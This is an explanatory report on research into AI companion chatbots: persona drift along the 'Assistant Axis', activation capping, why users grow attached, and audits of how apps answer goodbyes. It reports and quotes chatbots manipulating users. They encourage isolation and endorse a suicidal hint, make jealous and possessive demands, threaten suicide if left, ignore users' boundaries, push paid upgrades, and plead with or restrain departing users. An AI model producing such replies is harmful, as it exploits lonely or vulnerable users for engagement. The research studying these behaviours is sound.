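Persona drift can also make an assistant romantic. In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues showed how to measure this drift inside the model. They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all of which anyone can download.

A language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in dozens of layers before it predicts what comes next. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where the points lie when a model acts as the ordinary assistant and when it plays someone else.

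1. They drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and had a language model write five system prompts for each.
2. They put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and used another model to discard answers that didn't play the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one point for each role.
4. They repeated the questions with neutral system prompts, or none, to get a point for the default assistant.

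The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's point minus the average of the points for fully played roles, so it runs from playing a character to being the assistant. To find where a reply lies along it, one multiplies each of the reply's activations by the matching number in the axis and adds up the results. A high total means the model is close to its usual character.

This arrow might have been an artefact of how the researchers constructed it, so they also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which role was the assistant. It pointed much the same way in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. In Gemma, "romantic" was among both the five roles farthest from the assistant and the five traits least like the assistant's. Other roles and traits took those places in Qwen and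 Llama, so this is only a hint that a model playing a lover is far from its default.

The researchers then changed the model's behaviour by adding to its activations along this axis. When a system prompt cast Qwen as an economist and it was asked about its origins, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that made it. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant along the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A model far enough from its default can therefore invent a home town, a detail that xAI had to write into Ani's prompt.

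### Which conversations cause drift

To test whether ordinary conversation moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in coding, writing, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each of these four kinds, they invented five users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under test had no system prompt, so it had no instructions to adopt a persona other than the assistant.

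Coding conversations kept all three models close to the assistant persona, and writing conversations mostly did too, though Gemma drifted somewhat. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three well away from it. This happened whichever of three other models played the user.

| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a defined task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
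| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Editing and refining a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosures by a vulnerable user |

The right-hand column closely matches Roose's evening with the Bing chatbot, when he asked it about its nature, its feelings and its hidden self. Nobody measured that model's activations, so the resemblance isn't proof, but it suggests he had found an unusually efficient way to move a model out of character.

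A model is far from the assistant mainly because of what the user has just written, although the word "drift" suggests that it keeps moving on its own. The content of the user's latest message alone accounted for between half and three-quarters of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). It accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The model stays far from the assistant because a distressed user usually goes on to write another distressed message.

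So a change of subject should bring the model back to the assistant persona, and it did in one conversation where Qwen was playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, Qwen returned to the assistant's range and then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. But the Bing chatbot's relapse after the rake shows that earlier text can still affect a model's replies.

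A persona's distance from the assistant does not by itself make its replies harmful or romantic. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Drift weakens the trained character, and what replaces it depends on the conversation. With a lonely or affectionate user, one obvious candidate is a devoted partner.

### Two conversations with attached users

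Lu and colleagues followed some longer conversations in detail, with a person or another model writing the user's messages. In one, the user grew attached to Llama, which first answered that its primary goal was to provide assistance. Later it wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before," and its position on the axis fell steadily. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, writes in its summary of the paper that the model gradually positioned itself as the user's romantic companion. When the user no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and hinted at suicide, the model endorsed the idea instead of recognising an emergency.

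In the other conversation, the user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone. The model promised always to listen without judgement. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, it replied, "I will be with you forever," and promised never to ask them to change. This reply shows the same exclusivity as sample reply D, and no system prompt instructed the model to respond this way.

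Each of these is a single conversation that researchers set up to look for problems. They show that an ordinary assistant can become a possessive companion without being given a persona, but not how often this happens to real users.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a way of preventing drift, which they call activation capping. At certain layers, the software checks where the model is on the Assistant Axis. If it has fallen below a set level, the software moves it back up to that level, and otherwise it does nothing. The rule is

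h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Despite the name, the rule sets a floor.

Suppose there are only two activations instead of thousands, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the floor is τ = 3. A model in the middle of an emotional conversation has h = (1, 0.5), so its position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. That is 2 below the floor, and min(1 − 3, 0) = −2. The rule therefore adds 2 × v, or (1.2, 1.6), and the new activations are (2.2, 2.1). Their position is 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 2.1 = 3, exactly the floor. A model helping with code might have h = (3, 4) and a position of 5. Then min(5 − 3, 0) = 0, and nothing changes. The correction changes the activations only along the axis, so information in other directions, such as the subject of the conversation,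 stays the same.

The researchers set the floor at roughly the assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tested 1,100 prompts that gave the model a villainous persona and asked for something harmful. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, or by roughly half according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The emotional intelligence result matters here because one would expect a model kept to its professional manner to become colder.

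When the researchers replayed the two conversations with capping, both models stayed supportive and suggested that the user also turn to other people. Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. But the replays reused the original user's messages word for word, so the simulated user kept responding to replies the model no longer gave. A real person might have reacted differently to the more restrained replies.

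The reduction of nearly 60% was measured on requests for harmful help, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. The researchers didn't count declarations of love, and the evidence that capping prevents them is the two replayed conversations. A chatbot whose usual character is affectionate can also be romantic without drifting far. The three models were much smaller than the leading ones when the paper appeared, and unlike many newer models, none reasoned step by step before answering. Capping also requires access to a model's activations, which the company running the model has but an outside developer renting it usually doesn't. A company selling a romantic companion would have little reason to use capping, since it makes the model behave more like a consultant.

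### Tests of newer models

Later work has studied drift by reading what models write. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave personas to a GPT model, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Flash and followed them through long conversations. A persona told to be cold grew warmer and more human-like in all three models. A sarcastic one became less hostile, most clearly in the DeepSeek and GPT models. In each case the model was returning to its default way of talking.

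This result can be reconciled with that of Lu and colleagues, whose models moved away from their default, if the conversation gradually outweighs whatever the model started with. A cold persona written in a prompt gives way to the warmth that post-training instilled, and the assistant's professional reserve gives way to whatever an emotional user seems to call for. Both changes make the model warmer. Neither study found that models generally drift into romance, and an assistant that becomes friendlier over an hour is still far from declaring love.

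*CoMPASS*, a more direct test, appeared in November 2026. It had one model play users who try to form a one-sided personal bond with a chatbot, and scored after every turn how far the chatbot resisted or accepted. It combined four user personas, five ways for the conversation to develop and eight leading models, with five runs of each combination, for 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. This design is well suited to testing whether the drift in older open models also occurs in current commercial ones. Because the simulated user always makes the advance, it measures how models respond to advances but not how often they make the first one. Twelve turns is also short compared with nightly conversations with a companion chatbot.

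### How a written persona and drift add up

A written persona and persona drift can both lead a model to declare love. Ani's prompt made the model a jealous girlfriend from the first message, so no drift was needed. A general assistant starts as something like a consultant, but a long emotional conversation can shift it toward the same role.

It is less clear what happens to a written persona in a long conversation. The system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text with each exchange. If each exchange adds 100 words, a 1,000-word prompt is half of the text after ten exchanges and a sixth after fifty. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites experiments in which models strayed noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because they give the prompt less weight as the rest of the text grows. One might therefore expect a jealous persona to mellow over time, as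 the cold and sarcastic ones did.

A romantic persona, however, has more to sustain it than a cold one. By the fiftieth exchange, the text contains fifty replies in the partner's voice and fifty messages from a user who has probably answered in kind. The model can continue the romance from those messages even if it gives the prompt little weight, and its training in warmth and agreement also favours doing so. Jealousy may fade sooner than affection because post-training discourages hostility. Running a persona like Ani's for several hundred turns and counting the possessive replies would be an easy way to check this guess.

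Instructions meant to restrain a model weaken in the same way. If a company adds "do not flirt with the user" to its prompt, that instruction may lose influence in a long, emotional conversation, where the user most needs it. Microsoft got around this in 2023 by clearing the conversation after five turns. That works much less well for companion chatbots with stored memory, because a saved note that the user and the chatbot are in love goes back into the text at the start of every new conversation.

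## Why do people grow attached to software they know is software?

Thongbue Wongbandue wasn't sure whether the chatbot Billie was a person, and kept asking. Most people who fall in love with a chatbot know it is software. They become attached through the same habits that bond them to other people, and a companion app prompts those habits in many ways.

### From politeness to confiding

People treat a machine socially as soon as it gives a few social cues. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and saw people tell it personal things and credit it with understanding, as Chen and Hiniker recount. For *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues interviewed 15 ChatGPT users and 15 Replika users, and most of them said "please" and "thank you" when giving the chatbot a task.

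People who go from being polite to a chatbot to loving it usually confide in it along the way. When someone tells a friend something private and gets a kind answer, they feel closer, and the next secret is easier to tell. Chatbots are easy to confide in because they answer at any hour and don't gossip. One man Chen and Hiniker interviewed had told his girlfriend things that then reached all his friends. He felt safer with ChatGPT because he thought his secrets meant nothing to a big company. A student who used Character.AI was relieved that she could talk about her day without bothering anybody.

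### A responsive present, a shared past and someone there

Something more than self-disclosure must explain why people feel close to a chatbot and not to a diary. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) argue in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that users come to feel that a chatbot gives as well as receives, and that this feeling has three components.

| Component | What the user experiences | Product features behind it |
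|---|---|---|
| Contingent communication | The reply fits what I said, now | Fast, tailored replies at any hour |
| Relational continuity | We have a past together | Stored memory, chat history, a consistent style |
| Perceived subjectivity | There is someone there, with feelings and preferences | A name, a voice, a stable personality, emotional language |

A companion chatbot can seem like somebody, answer messages and keep a lasting history with a user. A character in a novel can also seem like somebody but can't answer a reader's message. The early chatbot ELIZA answered people without keeping a lasting history with any of them. Users of companion chatbots notice small losses in any of these three qualities. One person in the study wanted a character's old wording, emojis and excited punctuation back after a change. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if it would hurt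 the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

These accounts come from Reddit. The researchers searched 260 communities and used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, which gave them 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model classified 91% correctly but missed about a quarter of the teenage ones, and nobody verified anyone's age. The search also favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the results don't show how common these feelings are among teenagers. The three components are a sensible reading of what users wrote, but Namvarpour and colleagues did not test whether removing one weakened the bond.

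*How AI Companionship Develops*, a 2025 study that followed users over time, offers some evidence on the order in which the bond develops. People who credited a companion with more agency felt more as though they were in a relationship with it, engaged with it more and were more attached. This chain of associations held at all five measurements, but associations can't establish that each step caused the next. People's view of their own companion also predicted how they saw a generic chatbot not designed for companionship, so someone who has had one AI partner may be more inclined to see the next chatbot as a partner.

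### How the romances begin, deepen and end

Chen and Hiniker recruited 16 young adults through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform rednote, and by writing to people who had spoken publicly about an AI partner. Interviews lasted about an hour, and 12 participants also annotated screenshots of important moments in their chats.

Many users started talking to a companion chatbot when they were lonely, worried about exams or unhappy with a human partner. Some wanted to try out a fantasy, and others had seen someone else's AI romance on TikTok or YouTube. The relationship then became part of their daily lives. One woman talked to her companion for about two hours a day at first, but was soon chatting from the time she woke until she fell asleep. Another told her companion that she was pregnant, so that it would have a child for company whenever she returned to the real world.

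Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their companion. Seven broke up with it, and five of those went back. Some relationships faded because the person no longer needed the companion, for example after exams ended or heartbreak eased. Others suffered when the chatbot forgot what the person had told it, or when its replies showed how little it understood. One woman, angry with her companion, told it she was going to bed and got angrier when it wished her goodnight. Those who returned mostly described being lonely again, and one compared life without her companion to coming off drugs.

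Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people with AI partners, mostly women in their late teens or twenties. They contacted more than 200 people on rednote and accepted only those with an ongoing relationship and at least ten posts or comments about it, so the participants were committed and unusually public users. Ten of the participants also had a human partner.

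Pang and colleagues asked each person whether the relationship was virtual or real. The 12 who called it virtual had been with AI partners for a median of four months, compared with about 16 months for the eight who said it had begun as virtual and become real. Time may have changed their minds, but people who never came to feel the relationship was real may also have given up sooner, leaving fewer of them among the long-term users.

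### Partners written by companies and by users

A company-written persona is easier to start with because it requires no skill at writing prompts and may come with professional voice acting. One man in Pang and colleagues' study chose his persona because the app displayed her unspoken thoughts in brackets. He contrasted her with an ex-girlfriend who had always made him guess what she was thinking.

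Users who write their own chatbot partner can fit it much more closely to a private need. One woman gave hers the personality of her violent ex-boyfriend, including his jealousy and wish for control, because she missed him and had read that an AI could be tamed. Another modeled hers on a man who had rejected her, and wrote into the prompt that he didn't like her. When she asked the chatbot if she could be its girlfriend, it said no. Although she had written the prompt herself, she was hurt and felt that the real man had turned her down again.

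Writing the partner's character also creates a problem, because affection means less to users who have instructed the partner to show it. Six of the 30 users dealt with this by emptying their system prompts so that the partner could be independent, and one of them had come to feel that even giving the partner a prompt was "like bullying him". But the model keeps its trained manner when the prompt is empty, so the partner's character still comes partly from the company's default.

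A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study chose a Character.AI persona that another user had based on a book she didn't know, and was surprised to find the character possessive. She wanted companies to filter what such characters could say. By contrast, the woman who recreated her ex had asked for jealousy and knew what to expect. Neither study measured whether people become more attached to partners they have written themselves.

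### Experiments with warmer and colder models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the best test of what makes people attached, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Interviews can't show the cause when the people interviewed are already attached. As in the work on the Assistant Axis, the researchers steered a model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, through its activations. They steered it along a direction from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which meant that it joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. They made five versions, with doses from −1 to +1, where 0 was the ordinary model.

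Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model had access to earlier chats. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the positive doses with the negative ones in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

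| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal information | +2.5 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Helpfulness | No clear difference |

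The effects are modest, but they appeared with only a few minutes of use a day, in ordinary adults who had not gone looking for a companion. Attachment peaked at a dose of about +0.5, not at the strongest dose, and people found the warmest version less appealing. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28, already fairly close to that peak.

Over the month, people's enjoyment and attachment diverged. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose in every group, and faster with warmer models, while the feeling of being understood declined. Psychologists call this a separation of "liking" from "wanting", and it can be an early sign of dependence. In this trial, 23% of people came to want the model more while liking it less.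 The researchers estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

Calling this addiction would be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, and some of it may be ordinary sadness at something ending. The individual patterns also rest on only four weekly ratings of sadness per person. A smaller trial points the other way. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

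Repetition mattered in Kirk and colleagues' trials. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. After four weeks of repeated conversations, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once, though this comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

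People who discussed personal matters relied on the model 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, a much larger difference than the model's warmth made. This fits the idea that disclosure builds attachment, and it means that even a fairly reserved assistant can become someone's confidant.

Memory had surprisingly little effect on attachment, although people could easily tell whether the model remembered them. Relationship-seeking models even seemed more personalised when they had no access to earlier chats, perhaps because a warm reply feels like one from somebody who knows you. This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which lost memories caused quarrels and break-ups. The most likely explanation is that memory adds little in a month of short chats, but losing it hurts someone who has spent a year building a history.

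None of the five versions was designed as a lover, so the trial can't show how attached people would become to a model that declared love or acted jealous. But it is good evidence that a company can raise or lower attachment by changing a model's manner, even when users know from the start that they are talking to an AI.

### Knowing and feeling at the same time

Manoli and colleagues also surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, recruited on the survey platform Prolific and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord. Everyone had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika users reported feeling far more love for their chatbot, with an average rating of 6.6, compared with 2.4 for ChatGPT users.

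Many users who grew attached to a chatbot still hesitated to call it a person. One 52-year-old man considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but said he was "not ready" to believe that she had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but was reluctant to delete the app because doing so would feel like killing the chatbot. Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for cases like these, in which users are deeply attached to a chatbot but don't grant it the full status of a person.

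People can know that a chatbot is software and still feel close to it, because the belief comes from reflection and the feeling comes from the conversation. Readers cry over fictional characters in much the same way. One woman asked her Replika whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness, but she also knew that she could edit the software, and she then erased the conversation from its memory.

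Some users work at keeping the story separate from what they know about the software. Pang and colleagues borrow the term "magic circle" from the study of games, where it describes how players treat the rules of an invented world as binding while they play. One woman knew that her chatbot partner was "just a server sitting somewhere" but still felt butterflies when he asked about her day. When another woman's chatbot lost track of their history, she decided that he had amnesia from a car crash in one of their stories, to avoid admitting that the software had run out of room for the old text.

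Some users know they are talking to software but think it may have feelings and love them back. About half of the Replika users Manoli and colleagues interviewed thought the chatbot had genuine human qualities. In the survey, 28% of Replika users believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users.

### Do reminders reduce attachment?

Some laws now require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human. Health and technology researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that the evidence doesn't support the reasoning behind these laws, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They say users in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. The interviews and Kirk and colleagues' trial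 support this.

They also suggest that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder might lead them to confide more and grow closer. This is plausible but much less certain, and one small experiment found the opposite tendency. Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that behaved alike, and introduced one of them as a human. People disclosed more to the supposed human, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. But they were meeting the chatbots for the first time, and a reminder in the middle of a long relationship may work differently.

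Reminders can hurt. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study said it felt "really bad" when his companion mentioned mid-conversation that she was an AI. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a lonely person could feel even lonelier when reminded that their one source of support isn't human. They also warn that a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of one young person who died. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had wondered about, or believed in, sharing a reality with their companion in this life or after death. But neither source shows that a reminder has prompted suicidal thoughts. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

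A disclaimer is most useful to someone who, like Bue, doesn't know the chatbot is an AI. Users who already know learn nothing from "I am an AI", and anyone who thinks an AI can love won't see it as contradicting "I love you". The disclaimer also doesn't change the chatbot's responsive replies or its shared history with the user. Kirk and colleagues reduced attachment by changing the replies, and people who talked to the colder models were also less inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

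## How common are jealous and clinging replies, and do they keep users?

Commercial companions sometimes beg people to stay, which none of the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial was built to do. Users have received jealous and clinging replies from both companion apps and general assistants, though it is hard to say how often. In the best audit, five popular apps responded to more than a third of goodbyes with some kind of pressure, and to about one in eight with pleading or restraint. Such replies delay people by less than a minute and a half on average, and the most possessive ones also make people more inclined to quit.

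### Jealousy and pleading in real chats

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker returned to the 16 young adults with AI partners they had already studied, this time to examine what the chatbots wrote. Thirteen of the 16 shared parts of their chat histories.

Some chatbots made the relationship more romantic without being asked. One man set up a scene in which he and ChatGPT slept in separate rooms, and ChatGPT wrote itself into his bed. A woman who used Claude and Gemini received an essay that ended by thanking "my human partner", which could have meant a co-writer. When she asked about it, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed to a romance.

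Other chatbots asked for reassurance. A woman who used Maoxiang said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, and it repeatedly asked whether she meant it. A man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that his remark made it wonder whether "you'll stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. He hadn't mentioned the relationship or any plan to leave, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

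The clearest example of jealousy came from a Character.AI companion whose user also had a human boyfriend. It asked why she had another man, and reacted a little better when she started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, it sent her phone notifications, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" That message closely resembles sample reply E, "Why were you with Sam and not me?", except that it arrived during the visit.

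The worst case involved the woman who had unknowingly picked a possessive character from a book. The chatbot told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention. When she tried to break up with it, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

One woman's companion on an app called BIMOBIMO would angrily "block" her, and she had to win it back. She used up the app's free daily messages much faster when they argued, and then had to pay.

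Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Older software has milder versions, such as a button that makes declining an offer feel like disappointing someone. The term is useful because it identifies the impulse these replies act on. The man who comforted ChatGPT, for example, did what a considerate person does when a friend sounds worried.

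The word "deceptive" also suggests that somebody planned the effect, but chat excerpts can't show that. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to" hold on to users, but they saw only the replies, not the prompts, training or business decisions behind them. Another user had written the character that threatened suicide, and the app where the quarrels occurred might limit free messages for ordinary reasons.

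Interviews with 16 volunteers also cannot establish how common these replies are. Some volunteers had already posted publicly about their AI partners, the interviewers asked everyone about conflicts, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The study is good evidence that these replies occur on several kinds of product, but it also includes gentler replies. When a Replika user said that she wanted to go out and meet people, the chatbot encouraged her, though it added that she would always have it until then.

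### Complaints about Replika

A much larger set of complaints concerns unwanted advances. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* reports that its researchers analysed more than 35,000 Google Play Store reviews of Replika and found over 800 that mentioned harassment or other unwanted behaviour. In 22% of these, users described the chatbot persistently ignoring boundaries they had set, for example by repeatedly starting sexual conversations. Another 13% described unwanted requests to exchange photos, and in 11% users felt that the app was trying to manipulate them into paying for an upgrade.

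The 800 reviews are a little over 2% of the total, but the share of users who had the problem may differ, because most people never write a review and those who do may be unusually angry or pleased. The reviews also go back to 2017, so they describe many versions of the software.

The behaviour continued whichever relationship the user had selected, even for users who had signalled that they didn't want a romance by choosing sibling or mentor. It also continued after users wrote "no" or "please stop". Meta's Billie similarly flirted with users despite being labelled a "sister".

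Jealousy appears in users' accounts of Replika too. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite a Reddit thread titled "Does your Replika get possessive of you?", in which one user reported that the chatbot had said several times that it preferred the user not to date anyone else. They call the pattern "high attachment anxiety", a term psychologists use for people who constantly fear that a partner will leave. Applied to a chatbot, the term describes replies that express neediness, distress when the user is offline, and hostility when the user mentions other people, whether or not the software feels anxious.

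Knox and colleagues compare these replies with what a better-designed companion could say, such as "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." That reply is affectionate and offers to continue the relationship, so a company could remove the jealousy without making the companion cold. Their paper mostly proposes hypotheses for others to test, and its examples, like Chen and Hiniker's, show only that the pattern exists.

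### How six apps answered a goodbye

Measuring how common jealous and clinging replies are requires sending the same kind of message to several apps many times and counting the answers. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this for goodbyes. They first searched earlier conversations for 60 common expressions, such as "gtg" and "talk to you later", to check that people say goodbye to chatbots. These expressions appeared in about 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

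They then tested five commercial companion apps and Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose). They ran the following procedure 200 times on each app.

1. They opened a new account or a fresh conversation, so that nothing carried over from an earlier one.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges of casual chat.
3. They sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now".
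4. They saved the app's next reply.

Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies and marked those that used emotional pressure. They agreed almost perfectly.

| App | Goodbyes met with manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five commercial apps is 37.4%, the figure most accounts of the study repeat. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. With 200 goodbyes per app, the difference between PolyBuzz and Talkie could easily be chance, but the difference between either of them and Chai could not.

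De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six quite different types. The percentages for each type can be converted into shares of the 1,000 goodbyes sent to the commercial apps. These shares add up to slightly more than 37.4% because a few replies fit more than one type.

| Type | What the reply does | Share of goodbyes |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 12.8% |
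| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 7.9% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 5.8% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or forbids leaving | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 1.2% |

The most common type includes "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say to a guest. Emotional neglect and restraint are much closer to sample reply F, "Please don't go. I can't bear being without you." Together, these two types followed at most 13% of goodbyes. That is still a lot after four exchanges with a stranger, and at that rate someone who says goodbye every night would get such a reply up to about once a week.

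The paper's abstract describes these as "1,200 real farewells", which is misleading because a language model wrote the user's side of each conversation. The apps' replies were real, but the rates may be higher or lower for people who have used an app for months. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters from those the app displayed, so the rates for these apps partly reflect which characters are popular. The audit also didn't test for jealousy, because the simulated user gave no reason for leaving and mentioned nobody else.

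The market is also much larger than six apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. The study recorded and annotated the interfaces of five popular apps and found substantial manipulative design, game-like features and erotic content. This supports the general picture of manipulation in companion apps, but a study of interfaces doesn't provide a second estimate of how often chatbots plead with users.

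### Does pleading make people stay?

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then told them the required time was over and had them choose a goodbye to send. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

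In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange containing one of these replies and imagined that it came from an app they used. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
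| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the ordinary farewell. The paper's headline result, that such replies can increase engagement up to 14 times, comes from the first of these replies, which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60 and kept people 82 seconds longer. The most pitiful reply, which said "I need you", kept them only 26 seconds longer.

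People spent much of that extra time trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to go. About 43% answered politely, even when the chatbot had been rude. One person told it, "You have been more than enough", and another, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to return after eight that evening. Counting these messages as engagement is technically correct, but it wrongly suggests that most of these people wanted to stay.

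Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and everyone who replied to it showed some interest in what the thing was. Anger explained part of the effect of all five messages on how much people wrote, but not on how long they stayed, probably because angry people sent a quick complaint and left. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt had no measurable role, which isn't surprising after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. It could matter a great deal to someone who has spent a year with a companion, like the Replika users who felt they were abandoning somebody.

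The design may exaggerate the effect a little. The ordinary farewell closed the conversation, while most of the manipulative messages contained a question or promised more to come. The experiment had no condition with a friendly question such as "Are you doing anything nice tonight?", which would also have drawn answers. Participants were also leaving because the software notified them that their time was up, rather than for a reason of their own, such as having to catch a train.

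A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes and 15. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that such tactics do not need a long relationship. That holds for a message that relies on curiosity, but they did not repeat the test with the pleading messages, which might depend more on attachment.

The pleading and restraining replies held people for 26 and 47 seconds longer, but raised the intention to quit by 24 and 28 points, as the last column of the table shows. People shown these replies were also more willing to warn others about the app and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The teasing message held people longest, and its effect on the intention to quit was too small to tell from chance. A company interested only in keeping users would therefore choose the teasing message over the pleading one, although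 lawmakers have concentrated on simulated distress.

An intention to quit an imaginary app is weak evidence of what real users do. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants who broke up with a companion later went back, so people who dislike a companion's behaviour may still return to it. No experiment described here followed users for weeks to see whether clinging replies kept them or drove them away. The evidence supports the claim that these replies delay users from leaving by seconds or minutes, but they could either increase or reduce subscriptions.

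A 2026 research summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a chat if they perceive manipulative intent. Users who have seen "one more thing" several times may therefore learn to ignore it, which would make the effect smaller in daily use than in a single session.

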